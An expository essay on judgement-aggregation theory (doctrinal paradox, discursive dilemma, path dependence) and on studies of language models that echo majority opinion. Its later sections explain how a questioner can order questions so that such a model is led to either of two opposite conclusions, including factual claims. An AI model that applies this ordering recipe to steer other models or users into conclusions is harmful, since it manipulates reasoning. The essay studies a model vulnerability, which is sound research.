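# Steering language models that echo majority opinion by choosing and ordering the questions

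## How majority answers can contradict one another

Judgement aggregation is the study of how to combine people's answers to several connected yes-or-no questions into one set of answers for the whole group. It is part of social choice theory, the branch of economics and political science that deals with voting. The field grew from the observation that a group can contradict itself when it decides each question by majority vote, even if every member's own answers are consistent. The first examples came from courts and committees. The same can happen to a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, if it answers each question as most people would. Its answers may each be reasonable but contradict one another, and someone who chooses which questions to ask, and in what order, may be able to lead it to either of two opposite conclusions.

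### Three blocs and a phone ban

Suppose a public disagrees about mobile phones in a school. Three statements are at issue:

- P: Phones harm pupils' learning.
- Q: A school may restrict what harms learning even if parents object.
- R: The school should ban phones.

Everyone agrees that R holds exactly when P and Q both hold. Someone who thinks phones are harmless sees no reason to ban them, and someone who thinks parents should have the final say doesn't believe anyone else has the right to impose a ban. The public is split into three equal blocs.

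| | P: phones harm learning | Q: school may restrict | R: school should ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bloc (1/3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second bloc (1/3) | Yes | No | No |
| Third bloc (1/3) | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes (2/3) | Yes (2/3) | No (2/3) |

Each bloc's answers are consistent, but the majority answers in the bottom row contradict one another. Two thirds think phones do harm, two thirds think the school may act on harm even when parents object, and two thirds reject the ban that follows from those two views. No bloc holds all three positions.

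A few terms make this exact. A *proposition* is a statement that a person can accept or reject. The *agenda* is the set of propositions put to the group, together with their negations, so here it contains P, Q, R, not-P, not-Q and not-R. *Proposition-wise majority* means taking a separate majority verdict on each proposition, without regard to the others. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, writes it as a formula. If X is the agenda, n the number of people and Jᵢ the set of propositions that person i accepts, the group accepts

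F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = { p ∈ X : more than n/2 of the sets J₁, …, Jₙ contain p }.

The formula deals with each column of the table separately, so the majority answers it gives for different columns can contradict one another.

A set of propositions is *consistent* if all of them can be true together. It is *deductively closed* if it contains every proposition on the agenda that follows logically from its members, and *complete* if it contains either p or not-p for each p on the agenda. Each bloc's answers meet all three conditions. The majority's answers, {P, Q, not-R}, are complete but neither consistent nor deductively closed, because R follows from P and Q, yet the majority rejects it. Adding R would fix neither problem, because the group would then accept both R and not-R.

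### When the contradiction can arise

Majority voting cannot produce a contradiction on a single yes-or-no question, or on any number of questions that have no bearing on one another. List explains that a contradiction becomes possible once the agenda contains a *minimally inconsistent* set of three or more propositions, meaning that they cannot all be true but become consistent if any one is removed.

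The set {P, Q, not-R} is of this kind. Removing not-R leaves the first bloc's view that phones do harm and the school has the power to act. Removing Q leaves the second bloc's view that phones do harm but there should be no ban. Removing P leaves the third bloc's view that the school has the power to act but no reason to use it. Each bloc accepts a different two of the three propositions, so two thirds of the public accepts each proposition.

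Two propositions cannot produce this result. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one person, because each contains more than half the group. That person accepts both propositions, so if the person is consistent, the propositions are compatible. Three majorities may have no one in common. This is why Davide Grossi can say, in a tutorial on the subject, that majority rule works very well on agendas whose minimally inconsistent sets all have just two members.

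An agenda of the dangerous kind makes the contradiction possible, but it occurs only if less than half the group belongs to both the majority for P and the majority for Q. In the table, only the first bloc, one third of the group, belongs to both.

Many real distributions of opinion have no such pattern. List describes a condition, unidimensional alignment, in which people can stand in a line, say from left to right, so that on every proposition all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The person in the middle of the line then belongs to the majority on every question, and the majority's answers are consistent because that person's are. The three blocs cannot form such a line, because each would have to stand at one of its two ends. The first bloc is alone in accepting R, the second is alone in rejecting Q, and the third is alone in rejecting P.

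If nearly all of a public's opinions run along one political axis, its majority answers should be fairly coherent. Contradictions are more likely on questions that cut across the usual camps. It is hard to say how often they occur in practice. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) attributes the small number of empirical studies to a shortage of data, since many of the classic applications, such as court decisions, are rare, important and private.

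### From a courtroom to an impossibility theorem

R. Vacca gave an example of the problem in a 1921 Italian article, but the modern literature begins with two American legal scholars, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. In their best-known case, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is legally liable exactly when a contract obliged him not to do something and he did it. One judge accepts both points, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second, which is the same pattern as in the phone table. The defendant wins two to one if the judges vote on liability, but loses if they vote on each point and then apply the law to the results.

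Kornhauser later named this the doctrinal paradox. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) worried that the outcome of a case might depend on a choice of voting method that nobody had thought about. They did not think either method was always better, and they wanted courts to make that choice openly.

Kornhauser and Sager's earlier article, *Unpacking the Court* (1986), draws a distinction that is also useful for language models. A court whose judges each stick to their views will decide the same kind of case the same way every time, because the same votes give the same result. Kornhauser and Sager call this consistency, which is weaker than logical consistency across a whole agenda. They reserve *coherence* for decisions on different cases that fit one unified set of principles, and note that a court can lack it even if every judge on it has it. Similarly, a model might answer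 a repeated question the same way every time and still contradict itself from one question to the next, so repeating the question would never reveal the problem.

The philosopher Philip Pettit noticed that the problem isn't specific to law. *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit, 2001) describes a workplace where employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious and the protection would work. If their opinions split as in the phone table, they reject the sacrifice in a private ballot, but approve it if the chair takes a show of hands on each premise and then draws the conclusion that follows. Pettit called this problem the *discursive dilemma*. It is "discursive" because it comes with any attempt to reach group judgements on the basis of reasons, and a "dilemma" because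 the group must either contradict premises it accepts or adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject.

*Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a variant with a third premise, that the employees can bear the loss of pay. Each of three employees rejects a different premise, so each premise passes by two to one, but all three reject the conclusion that they should make the sacrifice.

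Majority answers can contradict one another even when people don't agree on a connecting rule as neat as "R exactly when P and Q", and real people rarely do. List gives an example in which the members of a government setting a budget also judge the connecting rule. A third of them accept that the country can afford a deficit, that if it can then health spending should rise, and that health spending should rise. Another third accept only the first statement, and the last third accept only the second. Majorities therefore support the deficit claim and the conditional, but a majority opposes the spending.

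The natural next thought is that majority voting is simply the wrong rule and some cleverer way of counting would do better. List and Pettit proved that a large family of alternatives fails as well. Their theorem covers agendas with at least two separate propositions and a compound of them, such as "P and Q", and it places three conditions on the method of aggregation:

- *Universal domain*: the method must work for every combination of opinions in which each individual's set is complete, consistent and deductively closed.
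- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who holds which opinion.
- *Systematicity*: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on what people think of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No method that meets these conditions always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of answers.

Under anonymity and systematicity, propositions with equal support must get the same verdict. With three equal blocs, P, Q and not-R each have the support of two thirds of the group, so the group must accept all three or none of them. Accepting all three produces the contradiction in the table. If the group accepts none, completeness forces it to accept not-P, not-Q and R, which is also contradictory because R requires P. The published proof extends the result to any group of two or more.

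Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. A group can drop it, settle some propositions first, and derive the rest from those verdicts. This restores consistency, but the results then depend heavily on which propositions come first.

### The same problem in rankings

The Marquis de Condorcet found a version of the problem in the eighteenth century, in votes that compare options two at a time. Suppose the school is choosing among three policies: a ban, lockers for pupils' phones during lessons, and no rule. The first bloc ranks them ban, lockers, no rule. The second ranks them no rule, ban, lockers. The third ranks them lockers, no rule, ban. Majorities then prefer the ban to lockers, lockers to no rule, and no rule to the ban. This is a *Condorcet cycle*. Whichever policy the school adopts, two thirds of the public would rather have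 one of the others.

It becomes a case of the discursive dilemma if we treat each comparison as a proposition. The three propositions are "the ban is better than lockers", "lockers are better than no rule" and "the ban is better than no rule". The first bloc answers yes, yes, yes; the second yes, no, no; and the third no, yes, no. These answers match the rows of the phone table. Transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, replaces the rule linking P, Q and R.

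Whether a cycle causes harm depends on how the questions are posed. The judge and legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued that cycles make inconsistency unavoidable for courts with several judges. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager replied that judges can choose from every legal rationale in each case, rather than between two in one case and a different two in the next. A person questioning a chatbot, however, can offer it whichever pair of options suits them. When the options vary along several dimensions, a chain of such choices can lead to almost any option, a result known as McKelvey's chaos theorem.

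### A model that mirrors the majority

A *majority-mirroring model* is a language model whose answer to each question follows the most common view among the people whose opinions it learned from. This is an idealisation, and experiments would have to show how closely any real system resembles it. If such a model had learned from the three blocs, and someone asked it about each proposition in a new conversation, it would say that phones harm learning, that the school may restrict what harms learning, and that the school should not ban phones. Each answer would fairly reflect the prevailing opinion on its own question, but the three together would be contradictory. A model that imitated any single bloc would avoid this contradiction.

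Conversations usually involve more than one question, however. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes by majority in January to promise lower taxes and in June to promise more defence spending. In September it must decide whether to cut spending elsewhere. Its earlier answers affect this decision, and the party must either stand by both or take one back.

A majority-mirroring model that tries to stay consistent with its earlier answers is in the party's position, except that the user chooses the order of the questions. A user who asks about P and Q first can lead the model to support the ban, but if the user starts with R and then asks about P, the model rejects the ban and then denies that the school may act at all. *The Condorcet set* links this dependence on order to exactly the situation in the table, where separate majority verdicts are inconsistent. List's theorem on path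 dependence gives the conditions under which one order leads to a proposition and another leads to its negation.

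## Evidence that language models combine opinions one question at a time

A language model learns by predicting text. If most people who write about phones in schools think that phones harm learning, a model that predicts their writing well should give that statement a higher probability than its denial. The same applies to every other statement, and nothing in the task forces the resulting answers to be consistent with each other. This reasoning behind the majority-mirroring model seems plausible but needs testing. The most direct test so far is an early study of small models that learned an invented language.

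### Training on authors with known opinions

Nobody knows the beliefs of everyone who wrote a real model's training text. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, avoided this problem by inventing both the writers and their language.

The language has 200 names and two relation words, R and S, and every sentence compares two named things. Betz and Richardson suggest reading the names as tennis players, R as "is taller than" and S as "is shorter than". The usual logic of height applies, including transitivity, and this is just enough to produce a discursive dilemma. The sentences "1 is taller than 2", "2 is taller than 3" and "1 is shorter than 3" cannot all be true, but any two of them can, as with P, Q and not-R in the phone example.

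Each simulated author ranks some of the players by height and has no opinion about the rest. An author's beliefs all come from one ranking, so they never conflict. The authors' texts contain only what they believe, often as short arguments that give two comparisons and then a third that follows from them. A society has 5, 15 or 25 authors, who agree from the start on the order of none, a quarter, half or three quarters of the players. In half of the societies the authors can write any comparison they believe, and in the other half only comparisons between players fewer than 50 places apart. Betz and Richardson created five societies of each of these 24 kinds, 120 in all, and had each society produce 101,000 texts, with each author contributing equally.

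Betz and Richardson then trained a separate model on each society's texts. The models used Google's T5 design, which learns partly by filling in hidden words. They started from random settings, so everything they learned came from the texts. To measure a model's belief that player 2 is taller than player 1, Betz and Richardson hid the relation word between the two names and recorded the probability the model gave to R.

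They compared this probability with the *vote ratio*, which for a sentence s and a society of n authors is

VR(s) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n,

where vᵢ is 1 if author i believes s and can write it down, 0 if author i believes the opposite and can write that down, and ½ otherwise. If a model combines opinions one sentence at a time, its probability for each sentence should be close to that sentence's vote ratio.

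The models' probabilities were close to the authors' vote ratio on sentences about which more than two thirds of the authors could express a view. The mean squared deviation was between 0.010 and 0.024, depending on the number of authors and what they could write, which means a typical gap of 10 to 15 percentage points. Where a third of the authors or fewer could express a view, the deviation rose to between 0.055 and 0.162, a typical gap of 23 to 40 points. When no author in the society could express a view, the vote ratio was one half by definition, but the models' probabilities were typically more than 30 points away from it. A model can therefore give a firm answer that reflects no majority on a matter its training text never addresses.

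To test whether the models contradicted themselves, Betz and Richardson took sets of three sentences that cannot all be true and ordered the model's degrees of belief in them from lowest to highest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃. The model violates the transitivity constraint if x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, and the excess, x₁ + x₂ − 1, is the *degree of transitivity violation*. If the degrees of belief are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the two lowest add up to 1.2, so the degree of violation is 0.2. In the phone example, two thirds of the public support each of P, Q and not-R, so a model that matched those shares would have a degree of violation of one third.

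Some models violated as many as one in five of the constraints, although no author had held an inconsistent belief. Models also tended to violate more constraints when the vote ratios of their own society violated more, with a correlation of 0.54. Betz and Richardson conclude that the models run into discursive dilemmas because they form beliefs sentence by sentence. This seems right for these models, but the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation between them, so something else must also have contributed. Betz and Richardson also found that further training on a model's own output removed much of the inconsistency.

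The implications for a system like ChatGPT are less clear. The simulated authors barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the median agreement within a society was 0.055. Members of most real publics probably agree more. Betz and Richardson say that their study only suggests hypotheses about models that learn from natural language, and that testing them would require systematic work on models of different designs and sizes. They mention a larger model, XLM-Roberta, which placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. It is hard to believe that most people think Paris is north of Warsaw, so plain error can also produce a cycle.

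### Majority answers and sampled answers

Betz and Richardson's measure of violation, which they take from fuzzy logic, is stricter than probability theory. If three statements cannot all be true, probability theory requires only that their probabilities add up to no more than 2, because at most two of the statements are true. The degrees 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 meet this requirement, and so do three degrees of two thirds. If everyone in a public answers consistently, the shares who accept each statement always meet it too, because nobody accepts all three. A model whose probabilities matched those shares would therefore be consistent under probability theory, and could contradict itself only when it had to answer yes or no.

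The measure also counts some cases in which the yes-or-no answers would be consistent. Degrees of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8 violate the constraint, but a model that accepted every statement it rated above one half would accept only two of the three. One in five is therefore an upper limit on how often those models would have given contradictory yes-or-no answers.

A lot depends on how a model gets from probabilities to answers. It could always give the more probable answer, or it could sample, giving each answer as often as its probability suggests. Operators control this partly through a setting called *temperature*. At temperature 0 a model always chooses the most probable word, at 1 it samples from its probabilities as they stand, and values in between favour the more probable words. In the phone example, the chance that a model gives contradictory answers on P, Q and R is as follows:

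| How the model answers | Chance of a contradiction |
|---|---|
| Majority answer to every question | 100% |
| Independent sampling at temperature 0.5, which turns 2/3 into 4/5 | 58% |
| Independent sampling at the public's shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 | 48% (13 in 27) |
| One bloc chosen at random and followed throughout | 0% |

The figure of 13 in 27 is the sum of two probabilities. The probability that the model accepts P and Q but rejects R is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27. The probability that it accepts R but rejects at least one premise is 1/3 × 5/9, or 5/27.

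A model that gives the majority answer is easier to steer than one that samples, because its answers are predictable. Someone who asks a sampling model about P and Q gets both desired answers only four times in nine, though they can start a new conversation and try again.

Betz and Richardson's models fell between the two. Betz and Richardson measured how extreme a set of beliefs is by averaging (1 − 2x)² over its degrees of belief x, which gives 0 if every belief is at one half and 1 if every belief is certain. Most models scored higher than the vote ratios of their society, so they had exaggerated its majorities. The exceptions came from societies with many authors who disagreed strongly.

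Larger models can give nearly the same answer every time, even when their settings allow random variation. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight openly available models a survey about affordable housing that 843 Americans had answered. Each prompt described a respondent by party and by whether they rented or owned their home, and the temperature was 0.7. For each combination of group and question, Cai and colleagues divided the variance of the model's answers by the variance of the human answers. The median ratio ranged from 0 to 0.28 across the models. It was 0 for three of the eight, so those models gave the same answer every time for at least half of the combinations.

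However, the answer a model repeats may not be the group's usual one. People supported a housing project less if it was an eighth of a mile from their home than if it was two miles away, but the answers from one of the models, Mistral 7B, showed more support for the closer project.

### Matching the answers but not the connections

Sampling each answer independently at the public's shares produces the same percentages on each question as choosing one bloc at random and following it on every question. A researcher who checks questions one at a time cannot tell the two methods apart, even though independent sampling leads to a contradiction about half the time and following a bloc never does. The methods have the same *marginal distribution*, or distribution of answers, on each question. They differ in their *joint distribution*, which is how often each combination of answers occurs.

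In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested two ways to make a language model answer like each of ten groups, such as Germans, women or conservatives. They used Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft. One method was to tell the model to answer as a member of the group. The other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model with extra training on Reddit forums where members of each group answer questions. The researchers collected 500 answers from each version to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about politics, religion, family and trust.

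On single questions, OpinionGPT came closer to the real answers than the unmodified model for all ten groups, and the persona instructions did so for nine.

Williams and colleagues then calculated, for each pair of questions, whether groups that scored high on one also scored high on the other, and compared the whole pattern of correlations with the human pattern. Two random halves of the human sample matched each other at 0.999, while shuffled data scored about zero. OpinionGPT, which had done better on single questions, scored 0.090 and the persona instructions scored 0.158, neither far above zero. Grouping the questions into 12 broad topics raised the persona score to 0.240, but OpinionGPT's fell to −0.018.

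One would expect this result from a model that handles each question separately, but it isn't proof. Williams and colleagues put every question in a fresh prompt, so no simulated person answered several questions, and the correlations rest on the averages of only ten groups. They also used only one small model. Nor does a poor match in correlations mean that the model's answers logically contradict each other.

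Other work looks at whole respondents. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) includes a baseline program that draws each answer at random from the real answers to that question. It is the strongest baseline on the distribution of answers and the weakest on correlations, which shows that a good match on single questions proves little. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) found that a model that filled in a questionnaire in a fixed order captured the relationships between answers better than one trained on single questions, but usually matched the percentages on each question less well.

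Filling in a questionnaire in order raises a further problem. Among real people, the share who accept both P and Q is the same whichever question the researcher starts from:

p(P) × p(Q given P) = p(Q) × p(P given Q).

This is not guaranteed for a language model, because it produces each of the four numbers in response to a different prompt. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) describes the same problem in statistics, where separately specified conditional models may not fit any single joint distribution, so the order of filling in the gaps affects the result. If a model's numbers are inconsistent in this way, its combined answers depend on the order of the questions even if no one tries to exploit this.

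Some evidence points the other way. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reviews several studies in which simulated respondents were more coherent than people. In one of them, Shi and Haupt found that the answers of simulated philosophers correlated too strongly across questions. Such a model answers more like an exaggerated member of one group than like a majority vote, and it would be harder to lead into a contradiction. But a prompt that describes a respondent gives the model a character on which to base every answer. The results may not apply when an ordinary user asks whether phones harm learning without describing a respondent.

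### What post-training changes

Training a language model to predict text produces a *base model*. The majority-mirroring argument applies most directly to base models. Companies then turn the base model into a helpful assistant through *post-training*, which uses example answers and people's ratings, among other things. Nearly everyone who uses a chatbot is talking to a post-trained model.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy from a Pew Research Center survey. Each model answered in its own words as a survey participant, and another language model sorted the replies into Pew's four options. The paper then measured the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the public's. This share was 25 to 27% for the base models and 37 to 46%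 for the post-trained versions. Spreading the answers evenly over the four options would have scored 27%, which is better than the post-trained models and barely worse than the base models. The base models did clearly better than an even spread on another measure, which gives credit for near misses.

The main reason is that the post-trained models kept giving similar replies, even at the high temperature of 1.5. Post-trained models generally did better than base models when they were asked instead to state what percentage of the public would choose each option. So a chatbot may be able to report what most people think without answering that way itself.

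These scores don't show that post-training moves a model away from the majority view. If 45% of the public chooses the most popular of four options, a model that always chose that option would mirror the majority view perfectly, but 55% of its answers would have to change to match the public's distribution of answers.

That requires knowing which answers the models settle on. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite three studies that used base models because the opinions of post-trained ones were skewed. Williams and colleagues cite Santurkar and others, who found that the opinions of OpenAI's post-trained models were closer to those of the demographic groups the company's raters came from. If so, a finished chatbot reflects a smaller and less varied group than the public, but it could still inherit that group's contradictions.

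*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American voters, legislators and Supreme Court justices, and one of its results fits the majority-mirroring idea better. Most of the models looked moderate overall because strongly liberal positions on some issues offset strongly conservative positions on others. Someone who always gave the national majority's answer would look the same. If 60% of the public took the liberal side on each of five questions about guns, that person would take the liberal side on all five, and they might be just as uniformly conservative on another issue. But many individual voters also have mixed views, and most of the models were about as mixed as the median voter, so the pattern can't show where a model's answers come from. Holding such a mix of views also need not be logically contradictory.

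### How often majorities contradict one another

Even a perfect majority-mirroring model would be safe from this kind of steering if real majorities were always consistent. List (2001), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, calculated how likely they are to conflict. If everyone agrees that R holds exactly when P and Q both do, a person can accept both premises, only P, only Q, or neither. Let a, b, c and d be the probabilities that a person takes each of these positions, and suppose that people form their opinions independently of one another. In a very large group the majority answers are almost certain to be contradictory if

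a + b > ½, a + c > ½ and a < ½,

and almost certain to be consistent if any of these inequalities is reversed. A selection of List's figures shows how much the result depends on small differences:

| Both (a) | Only P (b) | Only Q (c) | Neither (d) | 3 people | 101 people | 1,501 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 9% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 10% | 34% | 61% |
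| 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 22% | 99.9% | about 100% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 13% | 16% | 0.01% |

If the four positions are equally likely, the votes on P and Q are like two coin tosses, and both come out "yes" a quarter of the time. R almost always loses because only a quarter of people accept it. Shifting one or two people in a hundred to a different position is enough to push the long-run probability towards 0 or 1. The three blocs in the phone example are very close to the fourth row.

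For a public of millions, then, chance hardly matters, and the question is how often real opinion meets the three conditions. If every possible division of the public among the four positions were equally likely, one in eight would meet them. (For a given a below ½, the permitted values of b and c cover an area of a²/2, and 6 × ∫ a²/2 da from 0 to ½ is 1/8.) Real opinions aren't distributed at random, so this is only a rough guide to how restrictive the conditions are.

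The connection between people's views on P and Q matters more. If the two are unrelated and each premise has the same level of support, the majorities conflict whenever that level is between 50% and about 71%, the square root of one half. The upper limit rises as premises are added, to 79% with three, 87% with five and 93% with ten. If 90% of the public accepts each of ten unrelated claims, only about 35% accepts all ten. If people who accept one premise tend to accept the others, more people accept them all and the conflict may disappear.

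Survey data could show how often this happens, because surveys such as the World Values Survey record each person's answers to many questions. But surveys rarely ask about premises and a conclusion whose connection everyone accepts, and List's paper is purely theoretical. It does suggest that contradictions between premises and conclusions are more likely than Condorcet cycles, which become extremely rare in large electorates under plausible assumptions about people's preferences. Someone looking for a contradiction in a model that mirrors majority opinion would probably have more success asking about reasons and what follows from them than asking it to rank three options.

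## How the order of questions can decide the conclusion

Suppose P and Q together imply R. A language model that answers yes to P, yes to Q and no to R in three separate conversations has contradicted itself, but nobody who read only one of them would notice. If all three questions come up in the same conversation, the result depends on how the model treats its earlier answers. It could ignore them, take them back, or stand by them and accept what they imply.

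In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, Christian List (2002) worked out what happens when a decision-maker answers connected yes-or-no questions one after another and stands by the earlier answers. List had courts, governments and individual people in mind, but the results hold for anything that answers questions this way.

### Standing by earlier answers

List starts with an agent, which may be a person or a group, and an agenda of propositions. For each proposition the agent has an *initial disposition*, the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition by itself. List writes δ(φ) = 1 if the agent would accept φ, and δ(φ) = 0 if it would not. An agent may accept neither φ nor not-φ, in which case it has no view on the question. A group's disposition can be its majority verdict. A language model's disposition is the answer it gives in a fresh conversation.

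The *decision path*, Ω, is the order in which the agent considers the propositions. At each step it follows the *priority-to-the-past rule*: accept whatever follows from earlier answers, and follow the initial disposition only where they leave the matter open. Let φₜ be the proposition that comes up at step t, and Φₜ the set of propositions the agent has accepted by the end of that step. Φ₀ is empty, and at each step:

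- If Φₜ₋₁ implies φₜ, the agent adds φₜ.
- If Φₜ₋₁ implies not-φₜ, the agent adds not-φₜ.
- If Φₜ₋₁ implies neither, the agent adds φₜ if δ(φₜ) = 1, and otherwise adds nothing.

The *outcome set*, M(δ, Ω), is everything the agent has accepted by the end. It is always consistent, because the agent never accepts anything that conflicts with its earlier answers. A transcript of such a conversation would therefore look well reasoned even if the model's dispositions were contradictory, since each answer would be either what the model would have said anyway or a valid inference from its earlier answers.

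*Path dependence* means that the outcome set changes with the decision path. It is strong if one path leads the agent to accept some proposition and another leads it to accept the negation. It is weak if two paths merely have different outcome sets.

A chatbot that answers yes to both P and Q but declines to take a side on the phone ban would show only the weak kind. It would give no verdict if asked about the ban first, but it would have to support the ban after accepting P and Q. No order of the questions would lead it to oppose the ban, so a user could steer it only toward support.

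### The phone ban in six orders

The majority-mirroring model from the phone example is disposed to accept P (phones harm learning) and Q (the school may restrict what harms learning), and to reject R (the school should ban phones). Suppose it has already accepted the rule that R holds exactly when P and Q both hold. If each question covers a proposition and its negation together, there are six possible orders:

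| Order | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Does the model support the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | P: yes | Q: yes | R: yes | Yes |
| Q, P, R | Q: yes | P: yes | R: yes | Yes |
| P, R, Q | P: yes | R: no | Q: no | No |
| R, P, Q | R: no | P: yes | Q: no | No |
| Q, R, P | Q: yes | R: no | P: no | No |
| R, Q, P | R: no | Q: yes | P: no | No |

The model supports the ban in the two orders that put R last, and rejects it in the other four. In every order, it answers the first two questions according to its dispositions. Those two answers are consistent with each other but together imply the opposite of its disposition on the third question, so it answers that one against its disposition. A user can therefore reverse any one of the three answers by asking that question last.

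The three possible outcomes are the views of the three blocs. A fourth view is also consistent, that phones are harmless, the school may not act against parents' wishes and there should be no ban, but no order leads to it. *The Condorcet set* shows that a consistent view can be reached if and only if no other consistent view agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more. The fourth view fails this test because it agrees with the majority only on R, while the second bloc's view agrees with the majority on both R and P.

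A user can nevertheless get either answer to any one of the three questions, including P, a factual claim about how phones affect learning. If the user asks about R and Q first, the model has to deny that phones do harm, although nobody has given it any evidence about their effects.

*Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) gives a starker example. Most members of a government believe that a country has no weapons of mass destruction. Most also believe that the government should act against the country, and most believe that it should do so if and only if the country has such weapons. If the government first accepts that the country has no weapons and then accepts this condition, it concludes that it should not act. If it first decides to act and then accepts the condition, it concludes that the country has the weapons. Dietrich and List find the second result more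 disturbing, because a decision about what to do has determined a judgement of fact.

### Why opposite conclusions are possible

List's main theorem identifies exactly when an order of questions can reverse a conclusion. An agent's dispositions are *strongly consistent* if all the propositions it would accept could be true together. They violate strong consistency *with respect to φ* if there are two sets of propositions on the agenda, Ψ₁ and Ψ₂, such that

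- the agent is disposed to accept every proposition in both sets,
- each set is consistent taken by itself, and
- Ψ₁ implies φ, while Ψ₂ implies not-φ.

The theorem applies to any proposition φ on the agenda. One decision path leads the agent to accept φ and another leads it to accept not-φ if and only if the agent's dispositions violate strong consistency with respect to φ.

One half of the proof shows how to steer the agent. Suppose the questioner begins with the propositions in Ψ₁. None of them conflicts with the others, so the agent accepts them all. The questioner then raises φ, which the agent has to accept because it follows from what the agent has just said. If the questioner begins with Ψ₂ instead, the agent has to accept not-φ for the same reason.

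The other half shows that the order of questions can reverse the conclusion only if the agent's dispositions conflict over φ. Suppose some order leads the agent to accept φ. Everything it accepted along the way either matched its disposition or followed from earlier answers. Tracing the inferences back therefore leads to a consistent set of propositions that the agent was disposed to accept from the start and that together imply φ. If another order leads to not-φ, there must also be such a set that implies not-φ, so the dispositions conflict over φ.

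For the phone ban, Ψ₁ contains P, Q and the connecting rule, and Ψ₂ contains only not-R. For the claim that phones harm learning, Ψ₁ contains only P, and Ψ₂ contains Q, not-R and the rule.

With this recipe, the questioner also does not have to try all 3,628,800 possible orders of ten propositions. The questioner only has to find propositions that the agent already accepts and that imply the desired conclusion.

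List proves a matching result for the weak kind of path dependence. If the agent's dispositions are strongly consistent, then the order of the questions can affect whether it accepts φ if and only if φ follows from things it would accept but it would not accept φ itself. The chatbot that declines to take a side on the ban is an example. List (2004), the published article with the same title, describes these failures of rationality as necessary and sufficient for path dependence.

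Nothing in the theorem requires the agent to be a group. List's example of an individual is a person who finds each of these claims plausible when he considers it alone:

- Young people should be free to decide their own plans after school.
- If they should, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime by young people.
- If it does, it is justifiable.
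- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

If he starts with freedom and what follows from it, he concludes that national service is not justifiable. He then accepts that it reduces crime, but has to deny that this would justify it. If he starts with crime and what follows from that, he concludes that national service is justifiable, and ends up denying that young people should be free to decide their own plans. Both lines of argument begin with premises he finds plausible and use only valid inferences. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, apply the same theory to cases where the way a problem is presented changes what people choose.

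The order of questions can matter even if a language model doesn't mirror majority opinion. Betz and Richardson's small models contradicted themselves partly for other reasons, and large models may do so by making mistakes. The theorem applies whatever the source of the contradiction. Mirroring the majority is a reason to expect contradictions even in a model that has learned perfectly well from people whose own views are consistent.

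### A tax rise that nobody wants

In the phone example, steering always leaves the model with a view that a third of the public holds, but it can have worse results. In an example that List adapts from Pettit, three members of a government must decide on spending and taxes. They all agree that the government can increase spending on any two of education, health care and defence without raising taxes, but not on all three.

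| | More for education | More for health care | More for defence | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Suppose the government votes on taxes in January, education in February, health care in March and defence in April. It unanimously rejects higher taxes, accepts the education and health care increases by two votes to one, and then has to reject the defence increase that most of its members want. If it votes on the three spending increases first, it accepts them all and then has to raise taxes, which every member opposes.

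Once again, the government goes against its own verdict on whichever question comes last. Taxes come last in six of the 24 possible orders, and all six lead to the tax rise.

Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2013), in *Unanimity Overruled*, worked out when majority decisions taken in sequence can override a view that everyone shares. This can happen exactly when the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of four or more propositions. If the largest such set has three members, two earlier majority decisions would be enough to force any overruling. But any two majorities overlap, so at least one person accepts both decisions and therefore what follows from them, so the group can't overrule a view that everyone shares. In the budget example, forcing the tax rise takes three majority decisions, and no member belongs to all three majorities.

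As long as the connecting rule is fixed, the phone example has no minimally inconsistent set larger than three, so no order of P, Q and R can overrule a unanimous view. This changes if the rule is itself open to question, because P, Q, not-R and the rule form a minimally inconsistent set of four. If a user asks about P, Q and R before mentioning the rule, the model answers yes, yes and no. It then has to reject the rule that the school should ban phones exactly when they do harm and the school has the power to act, even though everyone in the public accepts that rule.

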